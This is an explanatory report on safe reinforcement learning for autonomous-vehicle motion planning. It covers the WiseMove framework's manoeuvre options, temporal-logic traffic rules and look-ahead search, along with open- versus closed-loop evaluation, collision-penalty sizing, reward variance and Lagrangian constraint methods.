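# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving motion planning: trade-offs between functionality, scalability and safety

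## Background: learning to plan a vehicle's motion in simulation

Motion planning is the part of automated driving that determines what a vehicle does over the next few seconds, such as whether it slows for a junction, when it pulls out, and what path and speed it follows. Engineers have long written motion planners by hand, as rules and optimisation problems. Reinforcement learning is an alternative in which a program drives in simulated traffic, receives a numerical reward based on how well it drives, and adjusts its behaviour over many thousands of attempts to earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning methods also account for collisions and traffic rules, during learning, afterwards or both.

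A planner can earn a high reward and still be dangerous, and making it safer usually means giving up something else. *WiseMove* (Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019) presents a software framework from the University of Waterloo for studying the trade-offs between functionality, scalability and safety in such planners. Judging how much a gain in one property reduces the other two requires knowing what the planner controls, how it learns, and how to measure each property.

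### Where the learned part sits

Engineers call the software of an automated vehicle a stack because each layer works on the output of the one before. The Waterloo group's stack had driven 100 km autonomously by the time they wrote. Its perception layer turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A behaviour planner then picks a high-level action, such as slowing down or turning left, by applying hand-coded rules to a coarse version of that description ("approaching the stop region", "in the intersection"). A local planner finds a trajectory for that action by searching among smooth curves that avoid obstacles, weighing, among other things, progress against jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Finally, a controller makes the vehicle follow the trajectory.

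Only perception used neural networks in that stack. WiseMove replaces the behaviour planner with one learned policy, and the local planner and controller with a set of others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes learned planners in other projects that output manoeuvres, trajectory-level commands, or steering and acceleration directly. Little of this work covers route planning, the choice of roads to the destination. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found no papers that used reinforcement learning for it. In this report, "motion planner" means the software that turns a description of the surroundings into manoeuvres and trajectories, and "ego vehicle" means the vehicle it controls.

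That definition excludes perception, and many experiments assume that perception is perfect. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested planners that received a detailed map and the true positions of everything around them. A planner that performs perfectly under those conditions could still hit a pedestrian whom the cameras missed.

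### A car approaching a stop line

Reinforcement learning models the driving task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the vehicle reached that state.

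In WiseMove, a car's state includes its position, heading, speed and steering angle. These variables cannot distinguish a car that creeps across a stop line after stopping from one that rolls straight through, so Lee and colleagues also record in the state whether the car has entered the stop region, whether it has stopped there, and how long it has waited. The action is an acceleration and a rate of change of the steering angle, both within limits. The transition function is mostly geometry for the ego vehicle, while for other vehicles it is whatever behaviour the simulator's builders gave them.

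A real car does not have access to the full state. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the planner receives an observation that may omit part of the state. In traffic, the missing part is often intention. Sensors can register that an oncoming car is slowing down, but not that its driver means to turn. A simulator can supply such facts directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) studied a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights and assumed that the ego vehicle knows the other car's route.

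The policy is the learned function from what the ego vehicle observes to what it does. Some policies return a single action, others a probability for each possible action. An episode is one attempt at the task. At the stop line it begins with the car some way back and ends when the car has stopped where it should, or when it collides, breaks a rule or runs out of time. At each step WiseMove deducts a little for straying from the reference speed or the centre of the lane, and at the end it adds a large reward for success or a large penalty for a collision or violation. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards:

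G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting also reduces the penalty for future collisions. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds away carries only about 37 per cent of its nominal penalty.

Three algorithms for this search come up repeatedly in the driving literature:

- DQN, from Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trains a neural network to estimate the return of every action on a short list, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.
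- DDPG, from Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, trains an "actor" network that outputs continuous actions, such as steering and braking, alongside a "critic" network whose estimates of their return determine how the actor changes.
- PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating it, and clips the objective so that a single update has little to gain from a drastic change.

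WiseMove uses DQN to choose manoeuvres and DDPG to carry them out. According to Li and colleagues, motion planning has since come to rely mainly on PPO and soft actor-critic, which encourages some randomness in the policy. In their basic form, all four algorithms treat a collision like any other loss of reward.

### Why the training takes place in simulation

A policy in training has to make mistakes to learn from them. Mnih and colleagues began with entirely random actions and lowered their share to one in ten over the first million video frames. Random actions are harmless in a video game, but Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards learning-based planning* that driving studies rely on simulators because the policy learns by trial and error, though they also mention a few applications on real vehicles.

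The other reason to train in simulation is the amount of experience a policy needs. Lee and colleagues trained each manoeuvre in WiseMove for a million steps before they trained the policy that chooses among manoeuvres. A simulator can put the car back at the same distance from the same stop line as often as necessary. As Bouton and colleagues point out, the algorithms only need it to generate a next state from the current state and an action. However, the policy learns to drive in the simulator's traffic, which may differ from traffic on the road. The transfer gap is the loss of performance when a policy is used outside its training simulator.

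### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation both test a planner on recorded traffic, but they can rank the same planners in opposite orders. The nuPlan benchmark by Karnchanachari and colleagues supports both, using 1,282 hours of human driving from four cities. In open-loop evaluation, the recording plays on unchanged while the planner proposes a trajectory at each moment, and the score depends on how close each trajectory is to the human driver's. In closed-loop evaluation, the simulator moves the ego vehicle as the planner directs, so each decision changes what the planner encounters next.

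The surrounding traffic in a closed-loop test may still follow the recording. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may run into it. Reactive traffic avoids some of these false collisions. nuPlan's reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead, while pedestrians and cyclists stay on their recorded paths.

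Dauner and colleagues used the same formula as a planner for the ego vehicle and compared it with PDM-Open, a small neural network trained to predict the human driver's path. The formula scored 38 out of 100 in open loop and 77 in closed loop with reactive traffic, while the network scored 86 and 54. In one scenario, the formula picked a different lane from the human driver, so it got a very low open-loop score even though it drove without trouble. The network predicted the human's lane correctly, but in closed loop its small errors fed into its next predictions until the car left the road. The comparison shows that closeness to a human path may be a poor measure of how well a planner drives. It does not evaluate reinforcement learning, because PDM-Open learned by imitation.

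Later work qualifies this finding. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving score. A newer open-loop score ignores that distance and instead rates collisions, departures from the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90 across eight planners, but it still misranked some of them. SafeDrive, the planner with the best safety sub-scores, came third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive caution, but that explanation fits poorly with their own figures, in which the two planners that overtook SafeDrive had lower progress scores than it did.

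The difference between open-loop and closed-loop results matters when a developer decides whether to release an update. *ContinualDrive* (2026) applied two open-loop checks to 12 updated versions of a learned planner. Between them, the checks approved seven versions. All seven scored below the original planner in closed loop, although the drop was statistically detectable in only three.

A more basic objection to open-loop tests, for a study of trade-offs, is that a planner cannot give up progress for safety, or the reverse, because the recording fixes how far the vehicle gets along its route, as *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, points out. Closed-loop scores, however, depend on the controller, the simulated vehicle dynamics and chance events in the scenario, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, so they mean little without a description of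 the simulator.

### Measuring functionality, scalability and safety

Functionality is how much of the driving task the planner completes. The simplest measure is the goal-reaching rate, the share of test episodes in which the ego vehicle reaches its goal in time. The other episodes receive partial credit for progress along the route.

Safety means freedom from collisions and violations of specified rules. Researchers can measure it by counting collisions and violations in test episodes, or prove it under stated assumptions, but neither method covers rules that nobody specified.

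Functionality and safety need separate figures. A goal-reaching rate of 90 per cent does not show whether the other 10 per cent of episodes ended in crashes or with the car waiting too long at a junction. Perfect safety on its own is easy to achieve. When Bouton and colleagues raised the penalty for a collision to five times the reward for completing the turn, the trained car stayed where it was.

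Scalability is how the work a planner requires grows with traffic, road types and the amount of experience. Lee and colleagues apply the term to both creating and verifying a planner, and the work for each can grow at very different rates. For training, one can record how many simulated steps or hours of computing a planner needs to reach a given goal-reaching rate, then add vehicles and measure again. For verification, a natural measure is the number of situations to check. Bouton and colleagues divided their intersection into a grid with 204 possible states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for a pedestrian. The two vehicles have about 162,000 combined states, and adding the pedestrian brings the total to more than 23 million. The researchers avoided the larger calculation by treating the car and the pedestrian separately and allowing only actions that were acceptable for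 both.

Any claim about safety also has to specify whether it concerns training, while the policy is still learning, or deployment, when the planner is finished. A crash during training only wastes some computing time in a simulator, but it is serious if learning continues on a real vehicle. Safety in one period doesn't imply safety in the other. A policy may crash thousands of times in simulation and end up driving well. A policy trained with a component that blocked its dangerous actions may never have learned to avoid them. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge a version of this second problem. Their method keeps the car out of risky states during training, so the policy's estimates for those states are inaccurate and the finished planner has to keep the restriction.

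### Three strengths of safety claim

The word "safe" can cover claims ranging from a tendency to behave safely to a mathematical proof of safety. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts these claims into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives matching formal definitions, writing each safety requirement as a function c that must not rise above zero. For a following distance, c could be the required gap minus the actual gap.

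With a soft constraint, training discourages c > 0 but does not rule it out. Bouton and colleagues trained one policy for their left turn with a penalty for collisions. In 10,000 simulated runs with a car and a pedestrian present, it collided in 0.96 per cent. Soft-constraint methods need no explicit model of the traffic, so they are comparatively easy to apply to new situations.

A probabilistic guarantee states that c ≤ 0 holds with probability at least p. For the same left turn, Bouton and colleagues trained a second policy that was required to have at least a 0.9999 probability of completing the turn without a collision. It had no collisions in 10,000 runs and took about 28 per cent longer on average than the first policy. However, 10,000 runs are too few to confirm that the policy meets the requirement, because one that only just met it would average one collision in that many runs.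 The guarantee instead depends on a calculation that uses a model of how the other road users move. When both road users were present, this calculation was an approximation that treated them separately.

A hard guarantee states that c ≤ 0 holds at every step. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that guarantee this in both training and operation, typically by checking each action before the vehicle carries it out. In driving, the guarantee is usually limited to legal safety, which excludes unavoidable violations that other road users cause. For example, the guarantee still holds if a speeding driver hits the ego vehicle from behind while it waits at a red light. The guarantee also depends on a model that covers all possible safety-relevant behavior of the vehicle and its surroundings. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that without such a model, provably safe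 methods do not apply and only the weaker kinds of claim remain.

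## WiseMove: manoeuvres, logical rules and look-ahead search

The Waterloo group built WiseMove because its hand-coded planner worked but was hard to extend. By August 2018, the group's car, a modified Lincoln hybrid, had driven 100 km autonomously on public roads. *Waterloo's autonomous vehicle program passes milestone of 100 km on public streets* reports a top speed of 35 km/h and stretches of up to two kilometres without intervention from the driver, who sat behind the wheel at all times. Handling more situations meant writing more rules, which Lee and colleagues expected to be very labour-intensive. Reinforcement learning looked more scalable because the planner could learn new behaviour from more practice in simulation.

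Paxton, Raman and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Neural Networks and Tree Search for Task and Motion Planning*, trained a simulated car to cross an all-way stop. Their system combined learned manoeuvres, traffic rules written in formal logic, and a search through possible futures before each decision. It had no collisions and broke no rules in 100 random test scenarios. Its architecture was also close to Waterloo's own, but Lee and colleagues found no code or other way to check the results, so they wrote and published their own version. That code has since changed, and Lee's *WiseMove Release (TOMAC-init)* points to a separate branch for reproducing the 2019 figures.

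### Choosing and driving a manoeuvre

WiseMove divides driving into options. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the usual notion of an action to include options, which are policies that act over a period of time. In WiseMove, an option is a manoeuvre with three parts: the set of states in which it may start, a low-level policy that turns observations into acceleration and steering, and a condition for ending. There are five options, and all but KeepLane have a precondition:

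| Option | What the car does | Example of a precondition |
|---|---|---|
| KeepLane | Drives on in its lane | None |
| Stop | Stops in the stop region | The car has not yet stopped there |
| Wait | Waits in the stop region, then drives on | The car has stopped and stays in the region until it has the highest priority |
| Follow | Follows the vehicle ahead | There is a vehicle ahead |
| ChangeLane | Moves to the other lane | The car is in neither the intersection nor the stop region |

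Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching the stop region behind a slower car. The simulator supplies the ego vehicle's own state and the relative position, speed, acceleration and waiting time of every other vehicle. WiseMove checks each option's preconditions. Wait is unavailable because the ego vehicle has not stopped yet, but the other four options are possible. The high-level policy, a DQN, picks one of them, say Follow.

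The Follow option has its own DDPG network, which stays in control until the car completes the manoeuvre, collides, breaks a rule or reaches a time limit. Lee and colleagues limit each option to one second and each episode to 20 seconds. If the car ahead stops suddenly, the high-level policy can therefore switch to ChangeLane within a second.

Splitting the task this way makes each part easier to learn. In Paxton and colleagues' version, time advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so 20 seconds of driving requires 200 control commands but only about 20 choices of manoeuvre if each lasts a second. Their low-level networks each had one hidden layer of 32 neurons. When a single network of that size drove without any choice of manoeuvres, it failed in 45 of 100 scenarios that had a stopped car in its lane. A network with 256 neurons failed in 33, and the full system failed in three. However, the full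 system also searched ahead, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the task.

Options limit functionality because the car can only do what they provide for. For example, none of WiseMove's five options is a left or right turn. Paxton and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy made out of options may be worse than the best possible policy, and that people still have to choose the options by hand. Reinforcement learning therefore saves less labour than it was meant to.

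### Traffic rules as formulas over time

A rule such as "stop before you enter the intersection" concerns the order of events, so looking at a single moment is not enough to check it. WiseMove expresses such rules in a notation based on linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

- G φ ("globally") means that φ is true at every step from now on.
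- F φ ("finally") means that φ is true now or at some later step.
- X φ ("next") means that φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before that.

The stop rule is:

`G(in_stop_region => (in_stop_region U has_stopped_in_stop_region))`

In words, whenever the car is in the stop region, it must remain there until it has stopped there. Consider two cars, one that stops and one that rolls through:

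| Step | Stopping car: in region? | Stopping car: has stopped? | Rolling car: in region? | Rolling car: has stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | – | – |

At step 1 both cars are outside the region, so the rule doesn't yet constrain them. They enter at step 2, and each must then stay in the region until it has stopped. The stopping car comes to a stop at step 4 and can leave at step 5. The rolling car leaves at step 4 without having stopped. No later action can undo this violation, so its run ends there.

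WiseMove detects the violation with a runtime monitor, a program that checks a logical rule against a run as it unfolds. The monitor works incrementally, so it does not recheck earlier steps when a new one arrives. WiseMove checks the rules at every simulated step of training and search, so a slow monitor would slow down both. Paxton and colleagues instead translated each formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state as the run proceeds. Checking a run then takes time proportional to its length, but they give the size of the automaton as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula with n basic statements. That is 16 for the two statements in the stop rule and more than four billion for five statements. Automata for practical rules are usually much smaller, but this growth is why a long rulebook could require a lot of computation.

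Two other rules apply at the intersection. `G(in_intersection => intersection_is_clear)` forbids the car from being in the intersection while other traffic is there, and `G(not in_intersection U highest_priority)` requires it to stay out until it has the highest priority.

A monitor can check only the steps that have already happened. Strictly speaking, a car that creeps along inside the stop region without ever stopping breaks the stop rule, because "until" requires the stop to happen eventually. But the monitor cannot report a violation at any particular step, since the car might still stop at the next one. WiseMove checks its formulas until one is violated, so in this case the time limit ends the attempt.

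### From violation to reward

When the monitor reports a violation, the episode ends at once with a penalty. If an episode lasts T steps, WiseMove's training maximises

V = −(c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹c_{T−1}) + γᵀR

where cₜ is the running cost at step t and R is the terminal reward, which Paxton and colleagues set at +200 for reaching a goal and −200 for breaking a rule.

The size of R matters because ending an episode also stops the running penalties. If a policy lost 150 points by driving slowly and awkwardly through the intersection but only 100 for a violation, it could do better by breaking a rule straight away. Paxton and colleagues therefore advise making penalties for rare events large compared with those that accumulate during the episode.

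This terminal reward is all or nothing. A car that rolls over the line at walking pace gets the same penalty as one that drives through at full speed, even though it came closer to stopping. Researchers still turn logical rules into rewards, but some now give partial credit. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages a driving model's scores over all the rules that apply to a scene, adds a small bonus for the fraction it satisfies, and subtracts a penalty for departing from an expert's controls. This reward does not directly include reaching the destination. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) adds formulas such as "a car is in front and too close" to training in a highway simulator, whose original reward covered only speed and collisions.

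### The car that learned to wait

When Lee and colleagues trained low-level policies from the published description alone, the results were unreliable. Training often failed to converge, and they had to pick good policies out of several attempts. They then added more logical rules during training. Some of these promoted exploration, such as `G(not stopped_now)`, which forbids the car to stand still. Others encouraged caution, such as a rule in Follow against getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Lee and colleagues trained each policy for 100,000 steps with and without the extra rules, repeated this ten times, and counted successes per 100 episodes:

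| Option | Without extra rules | With extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| KeepLane | 15.8 | 75.2 |
| Stop | 45.7 | 94.0 |
| Wait | 0.0 | 93.8 |
| Follow | 58.2 | 78.0 |
| ChangeLane | 52.2 | 93.7 |

The researchers attribute the jump in KeepLane mainly to the rule against standing still. Without it, the policy avoided the large collision penalty by waiting, as Bouton and colleagues' car did at its left turn, and so never completed the manoeuvre.

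The rule `G(not stopped_now)` formally requires that something bad never happens, although Lee and colleagues call it a liveness condition, which normally means that something good must eventually happen. Its form helps explain why it works so well in training, because it produces a penalty at the first step at which the car stops. If the rule instead required the car to eventually reach the end of the road, the monitor could not detect a violation until time ran out.

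WiseMove can ban KeepLane from stopping only because it divides the task into options, and other options handle stopping. A single policy for the whole trip could not follow this ban, since every car has to stop at the stop line.

These policies had only a tenth of the training of the final ones, so the table mostly shows how much faster policies learned with the extra rules. The results also varied a lot between repetitions. For KeepLane with the extra rules, the standard deviation was 37.9 successes, close to the maximum of about 43 possible with an average of 75.2, so some of the retrained policies must have done very well and others very badly. The extra rules made good policies much more common, but someone still had to test each policy before using it.

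### Searching ahead before each choice

A trained high-level policy can still pick a manoeuvre that leads to trouble a few seconds later. WiseMove can reduce this risk by using Monte Carlo tree search to simulate sequences of manoeuvres before the car carries one out. The root of the tree is the present situation, each branch is a manoeuvre, and each node below the root is the situation that results from it.

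*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025), a paper on autonomous racing, describes the four steps of each pass through such a tree. The program first follows promising branches to the edge of the tree (selection). It then adds a new branch there, such as ChangeLane after KeepLane (expansion), and simulates what happens next (simulation). Finally, it uses the outcome to update the value of every node along the path (back-propagation). In WiseMove, the monitor also checks the simulated future, so a sequence of manoeuvres that breaks a traffic rule gets a low value.

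The search has to be selective. With five options and five decisions in a row, there are up to 3,125 sequences, while Lee and colleagues' code makes only 50 passes by default through a tree five options deep. WiseMove uses the high-level policy as a baseline for the search. Paxton and colleagues specify how such a policy can guide it. From situation s, their search selects the option o with the highest score:

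score(s, o) = Q(s, o) + C · P(s, o) / (1 + N(s, o))

Q is the option's average result in the simulations so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, P is the learned policy's advance rating of it, and C is a constant. The search tries highly rated options early, but bad results soon outweigh a good rating. Suppose that C is 1, a success counts as 1 and a collision as −1, and the policy rates KeepLane at 0.7 and ChangeLane at 0.1. Q starts at zero for both, so the search tries KeepLane first. If the simulation ends in a collision, KeepLane's score falls to −1 + 0.7/2 = −0.65, and the search tries ChangeLane next.

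Paxton and colleagues also measured how much the learned rating helps. In 100 scenarios with a stopped car in the lane, the search failed three times with the learned high-level policy and 11 times with a hand-written preference for staying in the lane. Both versions could choose from the same learned manoeuvres, but with the hand-written preference the search went through many unnecessary collisions before it found a good plan.

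Planners of this kind are still in use. *TreeIRL* (2025) combines tree search with a learned policy for urban driving. *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (2025) searches over six manoeuvres without learned guidance. The search picks new branches at random, except that after a lane change it slightly favours staying in the lane.

### Results at the intersection

Lee and colleagues tested the complete planner at an intersection of two one-way roads with two lanes each. Up to six other vehicles start at random positions, and no vehicle turns. The ego vehicle has to stop, wait its turn and reach the far end within the speed limit, without a collision or a rule violation. The other vehicles follow a driver model from Paxton and colleagues, who call it aggressive. These vehicles accelerate to 25 mph (about 40 km/h) whenever they can, but also stop where they should,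 respect priority and keep a gap of six metres.

| | Success | Rule violation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 89.7% | 4.24% | 4.41% |
| With search | 98.0% | 0.60% | 1.40% |

Each row is an average over ten trials of 100 episodes. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the search, because the two rows start from different policies. The researchers retrained the high-level policy for every trial without search. For all the trials with search, they used a single policy that already succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes. The search added about six percentage points to that policy's success rate, not eight. This is close to the improvement of roughly 7 per cent reported in Lee and colleagues' conference paper. The better starting policy may also explain part of the drop in collisions. The remaining collision rate of 1.40 per cent represents only about 14 collisions, too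 few to estimate the true rate precisely.

Even so, the search seems to have improved safety without making the car overcautious. The three outcomes add up to 98.35 per cent without search, and the remaining episodes presumably ran out of time. With search they add up to 100 per cent, so practically no episode ended with the car still waiting.

According to the documentation of Lee and colleagues' code, look-ahead search increases the evaluation time from about five minutes to about 16 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. With search, each episode took about a minute to compute but covered at most 20 seconds of driving, so this version was too slow to control a real car. Training the high-level policy for 200,000 steps took only about 50 minutes. Stopping at 100,000 steps halved that time but gave a success rate of only about 75 per cent.

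Paxton and colleagues' program took about a second to run a search of 100 passes that looked ten seconds ahead, and they planned to run one search every second. They expected better code to make the search considerably faster. About a quarter of the search time went on updating the simulated world and working out what the other drivers would do, and that share grows as traffic gets heavier.

In Paxton and colleagues' system, the search predicted other drivers by running the same policies that controlled them, an advantage no real car has. WiseMove's traffic is deterministic, so its simulated futures can also match exactly what happens next. Real drivers are less predictable, and wrong predictions would probably reduce the benefit of looking ahead. In *Closing the Modelling Gap*, Balakrishnan later moved policies from WiseMove to a more detailed simulator.

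### Why monitored simulation does not guarantee safety

Lee and colleagues write that checking simulated runs typically improves safety but cannot guarantee it, because training is finite and neural networks only approximate the best policy. The rules are what Krasowski and colleagues call soft constraints. During training, the monitor penalises violations only in the situations the car encounters. Paxton and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving. In any other situation, the network's output depends on how well it generalises, and the training sets no limit on its errors.

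Search adds a check during deployment, but it covers only the futures that the program has time to simulate. It also ranks options without ruling any out, so if every sequence it has tried ends in a collision, it still returns the one with the best score. A monitor on the moving car would not help much either, because it reports a stop-line violation only after the violation has happened.

In return, WiseMove scales more easily than a calculation over every state, such as Bouton and colleagues', in which each additional road user multiplies the number of states. WiseMove never lists the states, so another vehicle makes each simulated step somewhat slower but does not multiply the number of checks. However, the 50 passes cover a smaller share of what could happen as traffic gets heavier.

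The three failures of Paxton and colleagues' full system show that a car can get trapped even when its predictions are accurate. Each time, the car was approaching a stopped vehicle while another car drove alongside at the same speed, so it could neither continue nor change lanes. It could only brake, and the simulated car's deceleration was limited to 2 m/s². At that rate it needs about 31 metres to stop from 25 mph, several times what a real car needs in an emergency on a dry road. Paxton and colleagues say that their planner avoids such traps unless it starts in one, and that it would normally leave about two seconds' warning for an emergency stop. They base this on simulations and did not prove that a safe stop is always available.

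## Putting safety into the objective: penalties and constraints

WiseMove discourages collisions and rule violations with a large penalty at the end of the episode. Simple algebra relates the right size for such a penalty to how much risk the finished planner is allowed to take.

### How much risk a penalty allows

Suppose that pulling out into a gap earns a reward g if it goes well and a penalty C if it ends in a collision, which happens with probability p. Waiting earns nothing. The expected reward for pulling out is (1 − p)g − pC, which is positive when

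p < g / (g + C)

With g = 1 and C = 50, a policy that maximises expected reward pulls out whenever the crash risk is below 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A driver who took that risk once a day would crash about every seven weeks. Lowering the threshold to one in a million requires C = 999,999.

Discounting makes the policy accept more risk. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a penalty of 50 that is ten seconds away counts as about 18, which raises the threshold to about 5 per cent. Waiting usually carries a penalty too, and if this is w, the threshold becomes (g + w)/(g + C). Once w exceeds C, even a certain crash scores better than waiting. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that may drive into an obstacle in its path for this reason. If C is too large, the policy becomes too cautious, as with the cars that learned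 to wait.

Published reward functions tolerate a great deal of risk. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took reward functions from nine papers and calculated the collision frequency at which driving and not driving would earn the same reward. None of the functions required safer driving than that of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. In at least 13 of 19 publications, Knox and colleagues also found that designers rewarded particular driving habits as well as good outcomes. For example, one reward function penalises lane changes, which discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

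A fixed C also gives a bump in a car park the same penalty as a high-speed crash. Some designs multiply the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the impact speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 m/s receives 67 times the penalty of one at 1 m/s. This ranks collisions more sensibly, but the designer still has to choose the overall scale.

### Why rare crashes make learning noisy

Simply setting C to a million causes a different problem. Policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO, use sampled episodes to estimate how to change the policy. In the basic version, each episode contributes a policy change that would make its actions more likely, multiplied by its return. The average over many episodes points towards a higher expected return, but the more the returns vary, the more episodes it takes to get a usable average.

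Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how much a rare, large penalty adds to this variation. Suppose that an episode ends in an accident with probability p and return −C, and otherwise has a return between −1 and 1. Then

Var(return) ≥ pC² − (pC + 1 − p)²

which is roughly pC² when C is much larger than 1/p. For p = 1/1,000,000 and C = 1,000,000, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, even though no ordinary return is larger than 1 in size. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take 100 million episodes. On average, the policy would train for a million episodes before its first accident, and that accident would then change it about a million times as much as an ordinary episode.

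The usual remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They add that any algorithm that learns from sampled episodes needs at least about 1/p episodes, where p is the probability of an accident, and they wanted p to be around one in a billion.

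"Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving" concludes that safety constraints belong outside the learned part. Its policy outputs "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby car that specifies whether to give way to it, go first or keep a distance. A conventional optimiser then finds a trajectory that fits these desires and satisfies hard constraints. The paper demonstrates the design on a merge in which cars from both sides have to cross over, but the demonstration used proprietary software and the paper gives no collision rates.

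The variance argument is strongest when accidents occur at their natural frequency and produce no signal beforehand. Neither condition has to hold in a simulator, where developers can stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road and penalise near misses, for example whenever the time to collision falls below a threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a continuous risk penalty of this kind with a collision penalty. The policy then gets useful feedback much more often, but what it learns to avoid depends on how the formula defines a near miss and which situations the developers chose to stage.

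### From a penalty to a limit

Instead of guessing C, a designer can specify how much harm is acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a limit d to the usual reward r. The task is to find the policy π that maximises

J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the drives that the policy might produce. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this as one of the most popular of seven ways to write a safety constraint. If c is 1 for a collision that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, J_C is simply the share of drives that end in a collision. Setting d = 0.02 then allows 2 per cent.

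Lagrangian methods find the matching penalty during training. They combine reward and cost into one objective,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is never negative. Training alternates between two steps. It first changes the policy to increase L while λ stays fixed, and then updates the multiplier with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

λ rises while the average cost is above the limit, so each collision is penalized more heavily, and falls when the cost drops below the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

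Suppose that d is 0.02, α is 50 and an early policy crashes in 12 per cent of drives. Each update then adds 50 × 0.10 = 5 to λ, which reaches 50 after ten updates. A collision is now penalised as heavily as it was with the fixed penalty of 50. But the policy takes time to adapt, and λ keeps climbing as long as the crash rate is above 2 per cent. Once the crashes stop, λ falls by only 50 × 0.02 = 1 per update, a fifth as fast as it rose. Until it has come down, the car drives more cautiously than the limit requires. If λ falls too far, the crashes return and λ rises again.

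Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such oscillations to the multiplier's lag behind the policy. One remedy, borrowed from control engineering, is to replace the standard update, which only accumulates past errors, with a PID update, which also responds to the current error and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more general controller that includes the standard and PID updates as special cases and reduces the oscillations further in simulation. Zhang and colleagues argue that PID updates add settings to tune and often do no better than the standard update in practice.

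Replacing the penalty with a limit doesn't remove the variance problem. When g = 1, the multiplier λ has to reach about a million to ensure that taking a risk of more than one in a million lowers the objective. Checking whether the expected cost J_C is as low as one in a million takes millions of drives.

### Why a limit on the average does not protect a single drive

Suppose the cost counts the seconds a car spends too close to the vehicle ahead, and the limit is an average of one second per drive. Ninety-nine perfect drives and one with 100 seconds of tailgating meet this limit exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its own safety theorem likewise bounds the expected cost but not the cost of every drive. Researchers can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of drives.

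A tight limit provides some protection because, as Wachi and colleagues use in their work, the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. If a policy averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per drive, at most 1 per cent of drives contain any. Discounting weakens this bound because unsafe steps late in the drive count for less. *AutoCost* (2023) notes that strictly meeting a limit of zero is equivalent to being safe in every state. With d = 0, however, the multiplier can rise but never fall, and no finite number of test drives can show that the average is exactly zero.

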